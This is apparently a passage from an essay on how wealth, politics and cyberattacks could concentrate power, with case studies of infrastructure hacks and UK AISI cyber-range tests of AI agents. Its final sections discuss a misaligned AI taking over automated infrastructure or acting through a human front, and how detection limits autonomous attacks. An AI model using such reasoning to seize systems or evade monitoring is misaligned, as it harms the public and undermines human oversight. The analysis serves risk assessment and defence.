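Governments can also take over a company's decisions in an emergency. In April 2025 Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, was preparing to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. The British parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law that day letting ministers direct the company. Jingye still owned British Steel, but officials could order raw materials and keep the furnaces burning.

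A company is harder to take over when its owner has powerful allies or controls another part of the supply chain. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving itself powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers in several countries ran short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

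Courts can limit these powers too. The US energy department used an emergency order to keep a Michigan coal-fired power station open past its planned retirement, and an appeals court struck the order down. *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that the court refused in December to reconsider. Such limits protect owners from government overreach, but they could also delay government action against a dangerous owner.

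### What political money buys

All these checks depend on officials and legislators being willing to use them, so a rich actor might prefer to influence the people who write the rules. The best-known evidence on whether this works is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 asking Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change, then checked whether the government adopted it within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles and recorded the positions of 43 interest groups.

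Taken alone, middle-income people's support predicted policy fairly well. Its estimated effect was 0.64, on a scale where 1 would mean that moving from the least to the most support took a proposal from certain failure to certain adoption. When Gilens and Page also included affluent people's support and interest groups, the effect of middle-income support fell to 0.03. The effect of affluent people's support was 0.76, and the effect of interest groups was 0.56. The government adopted about 45 per cent of the changes that four in five affluent people favoured, compared with 18 per cent of those that only one in five favoured.

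Critics replied that the rich and the middle-income group usually want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle group 47 per cent. Simulations by Bashir (2015) suggested that the original method greatly underestimates the middle group's influence when preferences overlap this much.

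Gilens and Page anticipated part of this when they wrote that ordinary citizens often get what they want, but only because richer people want it too. That may be right, but their model explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in what governments did, which leaves plenty of room for other explanations. It is also weak evidence about billionaires, because it uses people at the 90th percentile of income to represent the rich. They earned about \$146,000 in 2012, too little to pay for much television advertising.

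There is firmer evidence that donating buys access to powerful people. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a liberal campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. The people due to attend were all donors, but the group told only some offices this and described them to the rest as local constituents. Of the offices that knew about the donations, 12.5 per cent offered a meeting with the member of Congress or chief of staff, compared with 2.4 per cent of the others. Kalla and Broockman assigned the descriptions at random, so knowing about the donations probably caused the difference. They didn't test whether anyone changed a vote after the meeting.

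### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the US Congress on a large scale in 2026, mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation, while Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, wants stricter rules.

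NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least \$54 million and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it supported won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than \$63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it spent its money better.

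The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI regulation law and ran in a Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. Public First spent \$15 million to help him, Leading the Future spent \$8 million to defeat him, and he lost. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the race accounted for about two-fifths of the two networks' spending on all the primaries. The side that spent more lost, so money alone can't explain the result. Other politicians may still have concluded that writing an AI law invites an expensive campaign against them.

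If the spending was meant to intimidate, it also provoked a backlash. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of \$25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and that Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he wouldn't give again. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) says the AI committees changed tactics in response to opposition from both parties. Bot Mutiny reports that by late October, only 5 per cent of the committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

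When the industry did spend on such a race, it could still lose badly. Two committees put \$4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Candidates who win with the industry's backing may also go against its donors' wishes. Leading the Future spent more than \$2 million backing Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

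Musk spent over \$445 million, far more than both networks together. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts his spending for Republicans in Texas at about \$224 million, but Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, and an opinion that widespread is hard to overcome with money.

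Blocking a law is much easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop it. An industry content with the present rules could see most of the candidates it backs lose and still get what it wants from Congress.

### From donor to payment system

Elon Musk spent about \$290 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Donald Trump and other Republicans, and gained a role in the new administration. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, a White House unit with teams inside the agencies. Musk was its public leader, although the White House told a court that he was only an adviser without formal authority. The order required agency heads to give DOGE full and prompt access to their unclassified records and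 computer systems.

One of the first was the US Treasury's payment system, which handles nearly 90 per cent of federal payments, worth more than \$5 trillion a year. The administration said that DOGE needed access to find fraud and improper payments and to modernise old software. Treasury officials described the access as read-only, then discovered that one DOGE employee, Marko Elez, had briefly been given the ability to alter records in one system by mistake. They said they had found no sign that he used it.

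Nineteen states sued, arguing that the Treasury had broken privacy law by exposing people's bank details and Social Security numbers, and that DOGE might use the system to block money Congress had approved. A federal judge in New York halted DOGE's access on 8 February 2025. Another judge extended the order, finding that the Treasury had acted hastily and without proper safeguards, then relaxed it that spring as DOGE staff completed training and vetting.

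Higher courts were more sympathetic to the administration. Unions and a retirees' group sued over DOGE's access to Social Security records, and a judge in Maryland barred DOGE from the personal data because the government hadn't explained why it needed so much. The Supreme Court lifted that order on 6 June 2025 while the case continued, with three justices dissenting. In January 2026, after DOGE had had access for months, the government admitted to the Maryland court that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved.

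Musk, a major donor, helped elect Trump, received a position of influence, and saw his associates gain access to one of the most important payment systems in the world. His donations seem to have made his appointment more likely without being sufficient for it. He was also famous, had cut costs drastically at Twitter, and had campaigned in person. Timothy Mellon, who gave well over \$100 million to support Trump in the same election, received no comparable role.

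Musk did not acquire lasting control either. His authority came from President Trump, who threatened to cancel his companies' federal contracts when the two quarrelled in June 2025, days after Musk left government. By November the government's personnel chief was saying that DOGE no longer existed as a central body. But there would have been time for someone to copy the data. To stop payments, they would have needed permissions that the Treasury had once granted by mistake.

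### Where an AI needs a person or company

Since an AI system is not a legal person, it would need somebody to own shares, sign contracts, donate to campaigns or hold public office for it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might allow a company to have no human members and to follow a computer program's instructions. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and such a company would still need people to open its bank account and answer a regulator's questions.

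Supplying a service also requires a company, but the service may be the AI system itself. If a grid operator came to rely on one developer's AI agents, the developer would hold the contract while the agents did the work. The operator would need time to replace a misaligned agent, just as Ukraine would need time to replace Starlink. An AI system needs no legal status to persuade people, and it can draft a senator's speech or advise a minister on whether to approve a takeover.

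Investment screening and campaign finance rules both depend on identifying the person behind the money. If a founder held a tenth of a company's shares, each with ten votes, and always voted as an AI adviser recommended, identifying him would not reveal the AI's influence.

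## How internet connection exposes critical infrastructure

Utilities have given outsiders a way to reach equipment such as pumps by connecting their operational technology to networks. An owner doesn't need that connection to stop a pump, because they can tell an employee to do it. The equipment once ran on wiring that ended at the site fence, so technicians had to drive there to change anything. A remote connection saves the trip, which matters to a town with forty pumping stations and three technicians.

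### From a water tower to the internet

A small town's water supply can run without the internet. A pump lifts water from a well into a tower, and the weight of the water in the tower pushes it out of people's taps. A sensor measures the level in the tower and passes the reading to a programmable logic controller. Western Water's *Hackers hit water systems in seven states, FBI warns* (2026) describes these controllers as small industrial computers that do jobs such as opening valves, running pumps and tracking pressure. The program can be very short, such as one that starts the pump when the water falls to six metres and stops it at nine. An operator at the waterworks watches the level on a screen and can start or stop the pump from there.

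A water tower may stand miles from the waterworks, and a cellular modem is much cheaper than a buried cable, so a utility may use one to connect the tower's controller. If the mobile company gives that modem a public internet address, anybody in the world can try to connect to the controller. The contractor who installed the controller may keep a separate connection for repairs. Managers want pumping figures for bills and reports, so the operator's screen may share a network with the office computers. An intruder who gets in through a clerk's email might then reach the pumps. An operator on call at weekends may also put the screen online.

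A wind farm has a similar chain. The turbines feed a substation, where a controller reports their output to the grid company and passes the company's instructions back to them. A protective relay beside the controller opens a circuit breaker when the current becomes dangerous. The grid company supervises dozens of such sites remotely because keeping an engineer at each one would cost too much.

Old equipment makes the problem worse. Industrial hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, according to *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), written for the security company Bitsight. Many of the communication protocols it uses have no way to check who is sending a command, because their designers assumed that only the site's own staff could reach the equipment. Almost all of these protocols have secure versions, but few sites have adopted them. New controllers have a different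 weakness, because many include a web server or a link to a cloud service, and each extra feature can contain a flaw.

### What the exposure counts measure

Several groups count the industrial devices that anyone can reach from the internet. They contact huge numbers of addresses and record which ones respond using a protocol for industrial equipment. Their results differ a good deal. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts computers, which it calls hosts, while Bitsight counts the different internet addresses it sees in a month. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) gives the lowest of the recent figures.

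| Source | What it counts | Period | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Umbelino | Addresses seen in a month | 2025 | about 180,000 |
| Censys | Hosts, on average | Early 2026 | about 134,000 |
| Rodda and Mavroudis | Devices | 2025 | nearly 70,000 |

Part of the gap arises because the counts use different units. If a mobile company gives a pump controller's modem a new address every ten days, the controller can appear three times in a monthly count of addresses. A single host can also run several services, which probably explains why Censys has published a count of 129,000 hosts and, in *Global ICS Exposures* (Hannenberg, 2025), a count of more than 145,000 services for about the same period. The choice of languages also affects the count. Bitsight's total was around 170,000 when it searched for 13 languages and around 180,000 when it added two more.

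All of these totals count exposed devices, including some outside power stations and waterworks. Some are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Bitsight filters out the decoys it knows about but expects to miss some. Building systems use several of the languages it searches for to control heating, lighting and lifts. Some exposed devices may only report readings, and others may require a password.

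Even a device that controls equipment may control very little of it, or none at the time of an intrusion. In 2013, Iranian hackers entered the systems of a small dam outside New York City, according to *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The hackers could not have opened the dam's sluice gate because workers had disconnected it for maintenance.

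Exposure is still a weakness, and it is hard to reduce because it is often unclear who owns the equipment. Roughly 70 per cent of the hosts that Censys found, or about 94,000, use consumer or mobile networks. A researcher who spots a vulnerable controller there can identify the mobile company but often not the utility. The total number of hosts Censys found rose by about 4 per cent between 2024 and early 2026. But according to Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2*, exposure of four products that had interested Iranian hackers fell by between 2.8 and 30.9 per cent from June 2025 to March 2026.

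### Blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over operators' workstations at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. At one company, staff watched the cursor move and breakers open on screen while their mouse did not respond. The intruders had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. They also damaged the equipment that staff needed to restore power remotely.

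The staff instead drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The control centres were still not fully working two months later. The intruders had briefly come close to controlling three electricity networks, because they could send commands that operators could not cancel remotely. But they had no one at the substations, where staff could still work the breakers by hand.

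A year later, on 17 December 2016, a second attack hit a transmission substation north of Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the capital's power use at that hour. Engineers switched to manual operation and restored power in a little over an hour. This time the attackers had written software that sent commands to the breakers, which should make the attack easier to repeat elsewhere.

Joe Slowik, an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers also meant the software to disable protective relays, so that engineers would damage their own equipment when they hurried to reconnect it. A mistake in the program prevented this. If he is right, a well-funded team that had already blacked out part of Ukraine once still failed at the harder part of its plan, apparently because it hadn't tested the software properly.

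### Smaller effects in Norway, Poland and Britain

In April 2025 hackers got past a weak password on the control panel of a dam at Lake Risevatnet in western Norway and fully opened a valve. About 500 extra litres of water a second flowed out for four hours before staff noticed and closed the valve. The riverbed could carry about 20,000 litres a second, so the release hurt nobody. The dam supplied a fish farm and had no connection to the power grid. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers that August.

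On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and severe cold in Poland, cyberattacks hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) because their only purpose was destruction. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CERT Polska linked them to a group associated with Russia's FSB security service.

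No customer lost electricity or heat. The farms lost contact with the grid companies but kept generating, and security software at the heat plant blocked the program meant to wipe its computers. The owners did have to repair or replace damaged controllers. In August 2026 CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also included a second heat and power plant, which the attackers had reached through a private mobile network. Investigators needed more than three months to work that out.

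In July 2026, suspected Iranian hackers shut down a small British power plant for four days, according to *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026). The shutdown lasted much longer than the Ukrainian blackouts, but it had little effect on anyone else because the grid had enough other generators to cover the loss. A government source quoted in Business Today's *Landmark hit* called the plant "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity".

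### The attacks on American water systems

The most important incident of 2026 began in the United States on 27 July. On 7 April, the US Environmental Protection Agency, the FBI and two other agencies had warned that hackers linked to Iran were attacking industrial controllers and had already disrupted some water systems (EPA, 2026). The United States had been at war with Iran since February.

By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported attacks to the FBI. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, said attackers had locked operators out of controllers and disconnected them, forcing some utilities to issue boil-water notices and others to run their equipment by hand for long periods. In late August, CISA said attackers had targeted more than 100 exposed water systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA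 Confirms* (2026). That is about one in 500 of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems.

ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that workers in Braham, a Minnesota town of fewer than 2,000 people, found a fault in the well that fills the town's water tower. They isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. The tower held about two days' water, so most residents noticed nothing.

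A utility can work out its margin in advance. If it has a volume $V$ of treated water in storage and customers use $D$ an hour, the taps keep running for $V/D$ hours after the supply stops. Customers lose water only if the repair time $R$ is longer:

$$R > \frac{V}{D}$$

In Braham, the workers took 1.5 hours ($R$) and the stored water would have lasted about 48 hours ($V/D$), so they could have taken more than thirty times as long. Stored water runs out sooner when a tower is half empty or firefighters are using the hydrants. Most electricity grids store very little power compared with what customers use, so opening a breaker in Ukraine cut off customers' power immediately.

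In Clayton County, near Atlanta, a pump station failed in the middle of the night and water pressure dropped, so the water authority told its nearly 300,000 customers to boil their water, according to Straight Arrow's *12 states, 100 towns*. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated ground water can seep into the pipes. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) describes the advisory as brief.

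The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) says that the damage at each utility varied with whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could take over by hand. The worst effects reported to the FBI were flooding and loss of pressure.

Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces a CSIS table that lists 36 attacks in Minnesota, far more than in any other state, compared with nine in Michigan. One possible reason is that the same contractors had set up many of the sites. The FBI and EPA found similar network setups at several victims and warned that attackers can reuse a successful approach wherever a supplier has installed the same setup.

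CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* considers Iran the likely culprit, though the US government had not confirmed it. A group with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, but such groups exaggerate for publicity. In wartime, it is easy to mistake ordinary outages for attacks. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* reports that when American banks and air travel suffered outages that autumn, officials told Congress that maintenance and technical changes had caused them.

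### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government attributes to China. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026), Microsoft detected an intrusion in late 2022 at a water system in Guam, a US island territory with large military bases, and American intelligence agencies later traced the intrusion to China. Microsoft described the group publicly in May 2023.

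In February 2024, US agencies said Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. They concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services if the US and China came into conflict. China denies any involvement.

The group spent more than 300 days in the network of a utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which supplies electricity to two small towns. The FBI alerted the utility's manager by phone in November 2023. No customer lost power, and the utility removed the intruders and rebuilt the affected parts of its network. The intruders had collected information about how the utility operated its equipment, which would be much more useful for sabotage than for theft.

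The harm Volt Typhoon could do with its access to utilities is hard to estimate because nobody has seen that access used. Much of it was to office networks, and the intruders would still have had to get from there to the control systems. Some of the access may also have been lost as utilities replaced computers and changed passwords. But Volt Typhoon could choose when to attack, and if a hundred utilities failed on the same night, they would have to compete for the same repair crews.

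### Colonial Pipeline's own decision

The largest interruption among these cases happened because a company switched off its own equipment. Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021, criminals who had got in with a stolen password locked files on its office computers and demanded a ransom. There was no sign that they had reached the pipeline's controls, but Colonial shut the pipeline because it could not be sure that they wouldn't reach them.

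The pipeline stayed shut for more than five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and more than 10,000 petrol stations ran out of fuel. Colonial ran one section by hand for a time, then restarted the whole pipeline on 12 May after checking its systems. It had paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, then worth about \$4.4 million, for a tool to unlock its files. The tool was reportedly so slow that the company also relied on its own backups. US authorities later recovered most of the bitcoin.

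An attacker can therefore stop a critical system by making its owner doubt that it is safe to run. The criminals who attacked Colonial probably didn't intend this, since they wanted a ransom and the shutdown drew the attention of the US government. Their gang announced within a week that it was closing.

### Why disruption rarely becomes control

The Ukrainian crews could end the blackouts because people can operate circuit breakers by hand. Many valves also have a handwheel. Whatever an intruder has done to the controller, staff can run the equipment without it until somebody repairs it. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most of the American utilities kept operating manually.

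However, manual operation takes a lot of labour. In Plymouth, Minnesota, the attackers reached controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. If each of these 16 sites needs three half-hour visits a day, including the drive, that is 24 hours of work a day, or three people on full eight-hour shifts. A town could manage this for a week, but a city with 500 stations would need about 94 people. The more a utility has automated, the fewer people it has who know how to do this work, which supports Carlsmith's view that a misaligned AI system would find highly automated infrastructure easier to take over.

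Mechanical safety devices limit the damage in the meantime. A water tower has an overflow pipe, so if a pump never stops, the excess water spills onto the ground instead of bursting the tank. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and no network message can prevent it. But each device protects against only one danger, so a relief valve does nothing about a wrong dose of chlorine. Many protective relays are also now computers, which is why the attackers in Kyiv could hope to disable them.

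Steering a process also requires knowledge of the site. A controller may hold hundreds of numbered values with nothing to show which one controls the chlorine pump. An intruder who wants to direct the plant for weeks must know how it normally behaves, because changing values at random will probably cause a fault that brings an engineer. Locking the staff out requires much less understanding, which may be why the attackers of July 2026 so often did that. Simple machines are an exception. An intruder needs no special knowledge of a shop to know that warming its refrigerators will spoil the milk. In the autumn of 2026, hackers raised the temperature of hundreds of supermarket refrigerators in Europe to as much as 49°C, according to NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*.

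The owner can also cut the connection. Plymouth disconnected its controllers from the mobile network and ran the sites by hand until the breach was over. Disconnecting temporarily deprives both the owner and the attacker of remote control, but any changes the attacker has already made to the controllers remain. A disconnected controller keeps running the last program it received, so staff have to check that program before they trust it again.

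All four of these obstacles depend on somebody noticing that something is wrong. In an advisory of 22 July, CISA said that Iranian hackers had tampered with controllers so that equipment could become unsafe without warning the operators (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At least one American organisation found altered programs at several sites. An operator whose screen looks normal has no reason to send anyone to turn a handwheel, and few utilities would catch the change any other way. Umbelino cites Dragos's finding that fewer than 10 per cent of operational networks have any monitoring.

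The best reason to think that an intruder could control a critical system for a long time is that it happened once, at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet, a program built by the United States and Israel and discovered in 2010, made the plant's centrifuges destroy themselves while the operators saw normal readings. 80,000 Hours points out that the centrifuges had no connection to the internet. The program may have destroyed about a thousand of them over several months, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

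Secret manipulation is of limited use to anyone seeking power. It can ruin machines for as long as the owner blames the failures on bad luck. But an attacker who wants to sell a utility's water, or demand a political concession for it, has to reveal that he controls it, and the owner will then send engineers to the site to regain control. A threat may still work without control if the owner fears another outage more than giving in. Colonial Pipeline paid its ransom under that kind of pressure.

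### What money adds

The attack on the Norwegian dam took only a weak password and a few minutes, so wealth would have given an attacker little advantage. It mattered far more for Stuxnet. Its makers reportedly tested it on centrifuges like Iran's, which meant obtaining and housing the machines and employing people who understood them. Money pays for such specialists, the equipment they practise on and the months they spend learning a site. The Kyiv attackers might have caught their mistake if they had run a full rehearsal on the same relays.

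Money goes much further where sites are alike. Suppose that learning to disrupt one site costs $F$, and adapting the work to each further site costs $c$. The cost of disrupting $n$ sites is then

$$C(n) = F + (n-1)\,c$$

If breaking into the first site costs an attacker \$200,000 and each additional identical site costs \$2,000, twenty sites cost \$238,000, or about \$12,000 each. If the sites are so different that the attacker has to learn each one from scratch, twenty cost \$4 million. Umbelino gives the example of a contractor who installs the same equipment in the same way for twenty customers, so anyone who gets into one can get into the other nineteen. Capable AI systems could lower the cost of the first break-in by supplying expertise that attackers now have to hire.

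The formula covers only disruption. To keep control of the twenty sites, the attacker would also have to monitor each one continuously and counter whatever its staff did. He could pay for more software and more operators, but the staff at each site have the handwheel and the keys to the building, and they can call the police. Bribing those employees or replacing them with machines could do more to overcome this obstacle than improving the attack software.

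Some knowledge is also hard to buy because only the plant has it. An attacker can buy the same model of controller second-hand, but that won't reveal the wiring, programming and decades of repairs that make one waterworks different from the next. Intruders try to steal this knowledge instead. Dragos's review of 2025 found that they were taking configuration files and alarm records to learn how physical processes work. Umbelino regards learning this as the last barrier to causing physical damage. That seems too strong, since many of the attacks above succeeded technically but engineers still went to the site and dealt with them.

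### Defences, and why small utilities lack them

The cheapest defence is to take controllers off the public internet. CISA advises sending remote access through a gateway that checks who is connecting, rather than straight to the controller, and replacing default passwords. It also tells utilities to keep a clean copy of each controller's program. Some controllers have a physical key switch that blocks changes to the program and can't be turned remotely.

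A utility can protect its controls from intruders who break into the office network first by putting the controls on a separate network and allowing only a short list of connections between the two. A one-way device can send pumping figures to the billing department and block anything from coming back. If Colonial had been confident in such a boundary, it might have kept the fuel moving while it repaired its office computers.

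Equipment kept off the public internet can still be attacked. The FBI and EPA suggested that utilities with cellular modems consider a private mobile network, which keeps equipment out of public view. A few days later, CERT Polska disclosed that attackers had reached the second Polish plant through a private mobile network. The advice is still sound because a private network blocks anyone who is only scanning the internet, but it can't be the only barrier.

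The two agencies also tell utilities to practise manual operation. An exercise can reveal that a valve has rusted shut, or that the only employee who knew the procedure has retired. Practice helps a utility cope with any kind of failure, including a dead modem, so it is useful even if the utility is never hacked.

A town like Braham may have a handful of people to run its water, sewers and roads, none of them a security specialist. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) reports that experts think funding has not kept pace with the threat. Replacing a working controller is hard to justify to customers who will pay for it through their water bills. Some utilities may not know what they have connected. CISA warned that staff, suppliers or contractors may have installed unrecorded modems, and advised even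 organisations with mature security to check their outside connections.

American law places few requirements on the smallest water systems. Since 2018, water utilities have had to assess their risks, including cyberattacks, but only if they serve more than 3,300 people. In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states sued, and two water industry associations joined them, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers and that small towns could not afford the work. The EPA withdrew the rule that October.

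About six weeks later, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard got into a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and left an anti-Israel message on its screen. Censys' *Research Report* (2024) says the controller was open to the internet and of a type known to come with a default password. The utility switched the station to manual operation. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, reports growing support for stricter oversight and more funding since the 2026 attacks. Oversight and funding need to come together, because fines won't help a town find its forgotten modems if it can't pay a technician to look for them.

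## What AI agents have done to connected systems

Many intruders who reach a utility's network get no further because they lack skill or patience, and AI agents might supply both. It is hard to tell which steps in a real attack were taken by people and which by a model, so the clearest measurements come from simulated networks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents in simulated networks that it calls ranges. In one range, The Last Ones, an agent starts with access to a fictional company's network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a person would need about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its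 10 runs.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 out of 10 runs. Chance could explain the improvement over the earlier version, since ten runs are very few. But the newer version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had got stuck on the ordinary office systems in that test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also failed Cooling Tower in its first test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

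AISI also estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI's estimates for the best models are rough because only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more.

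### A harder network

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a tougher range, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders planted no route for an attacker to find. The agent has a connection but no login, and must gain administrator control of the research computers.

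Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never solved Zero Energy, although The Decoder reports that it had the best result on The Last Ones a few months earlier.

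| Range | Model | Runs finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in later results |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
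| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts don't prove that a model always succeeds, because a model with a 78 per cent success rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. But the contrast with Sol is too large to be luck.

The Astra models had several advantages that a real attacker would lack. AISI had switched off their safeguards. A mistake in the setup gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Some of Windows' security features were off for technical reasons, and the computers lacked the latest updates. Most importantly, software protected the individual computers, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them.

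A watchful defender could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success, because the risk of detection adds up over many steps. If each step has a 2 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acts on in time, an attacker has a 52 per cent chance of completing 32 steps without being stopped. At 5 per cent per step, that falls to 19 per cent. An attacker who fails in a test range can start again, but in a live network the first failure may lead the owner to change every password. Speed helps the attacker by giving the owner less time to act. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, but its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so it could have started after staff went home and finished before they returned.

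In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Both points seem right, and the second matters more for a small water company, which probably has no one watching its network at night.

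The median Zero Energy run cost \$168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, down from \$429 with GPT-6 Astra. The bribe that the C&M Software developer allegedly took would pay for 16 runs at the lower price. A criminal who bought a typical login from an access broker would pay more for the login than for the AI labour to exploit it. Cheap AI labour should also narrow the price gap between an ordinary employee's login and an administrator's, since an agent could do the extra work that the ordinary login requires.

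### OpenAI's Critical classification

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cyber capability, the first time it had given any model that rating. Critical is the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the version published in April 2025, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

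The rating describes what a model could do, so it doesn't mean Astra has attacked a power grid. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later but reserved its full cyber abilities for a small group.

Outside tests broadly support the classification. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra found several previously unknown flaws, which Sol had missed, in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the makers. Zero Energy resembles the framework's second test because AISI gave the models an objective and left them to devise the attack, but it is still a small simulated network.

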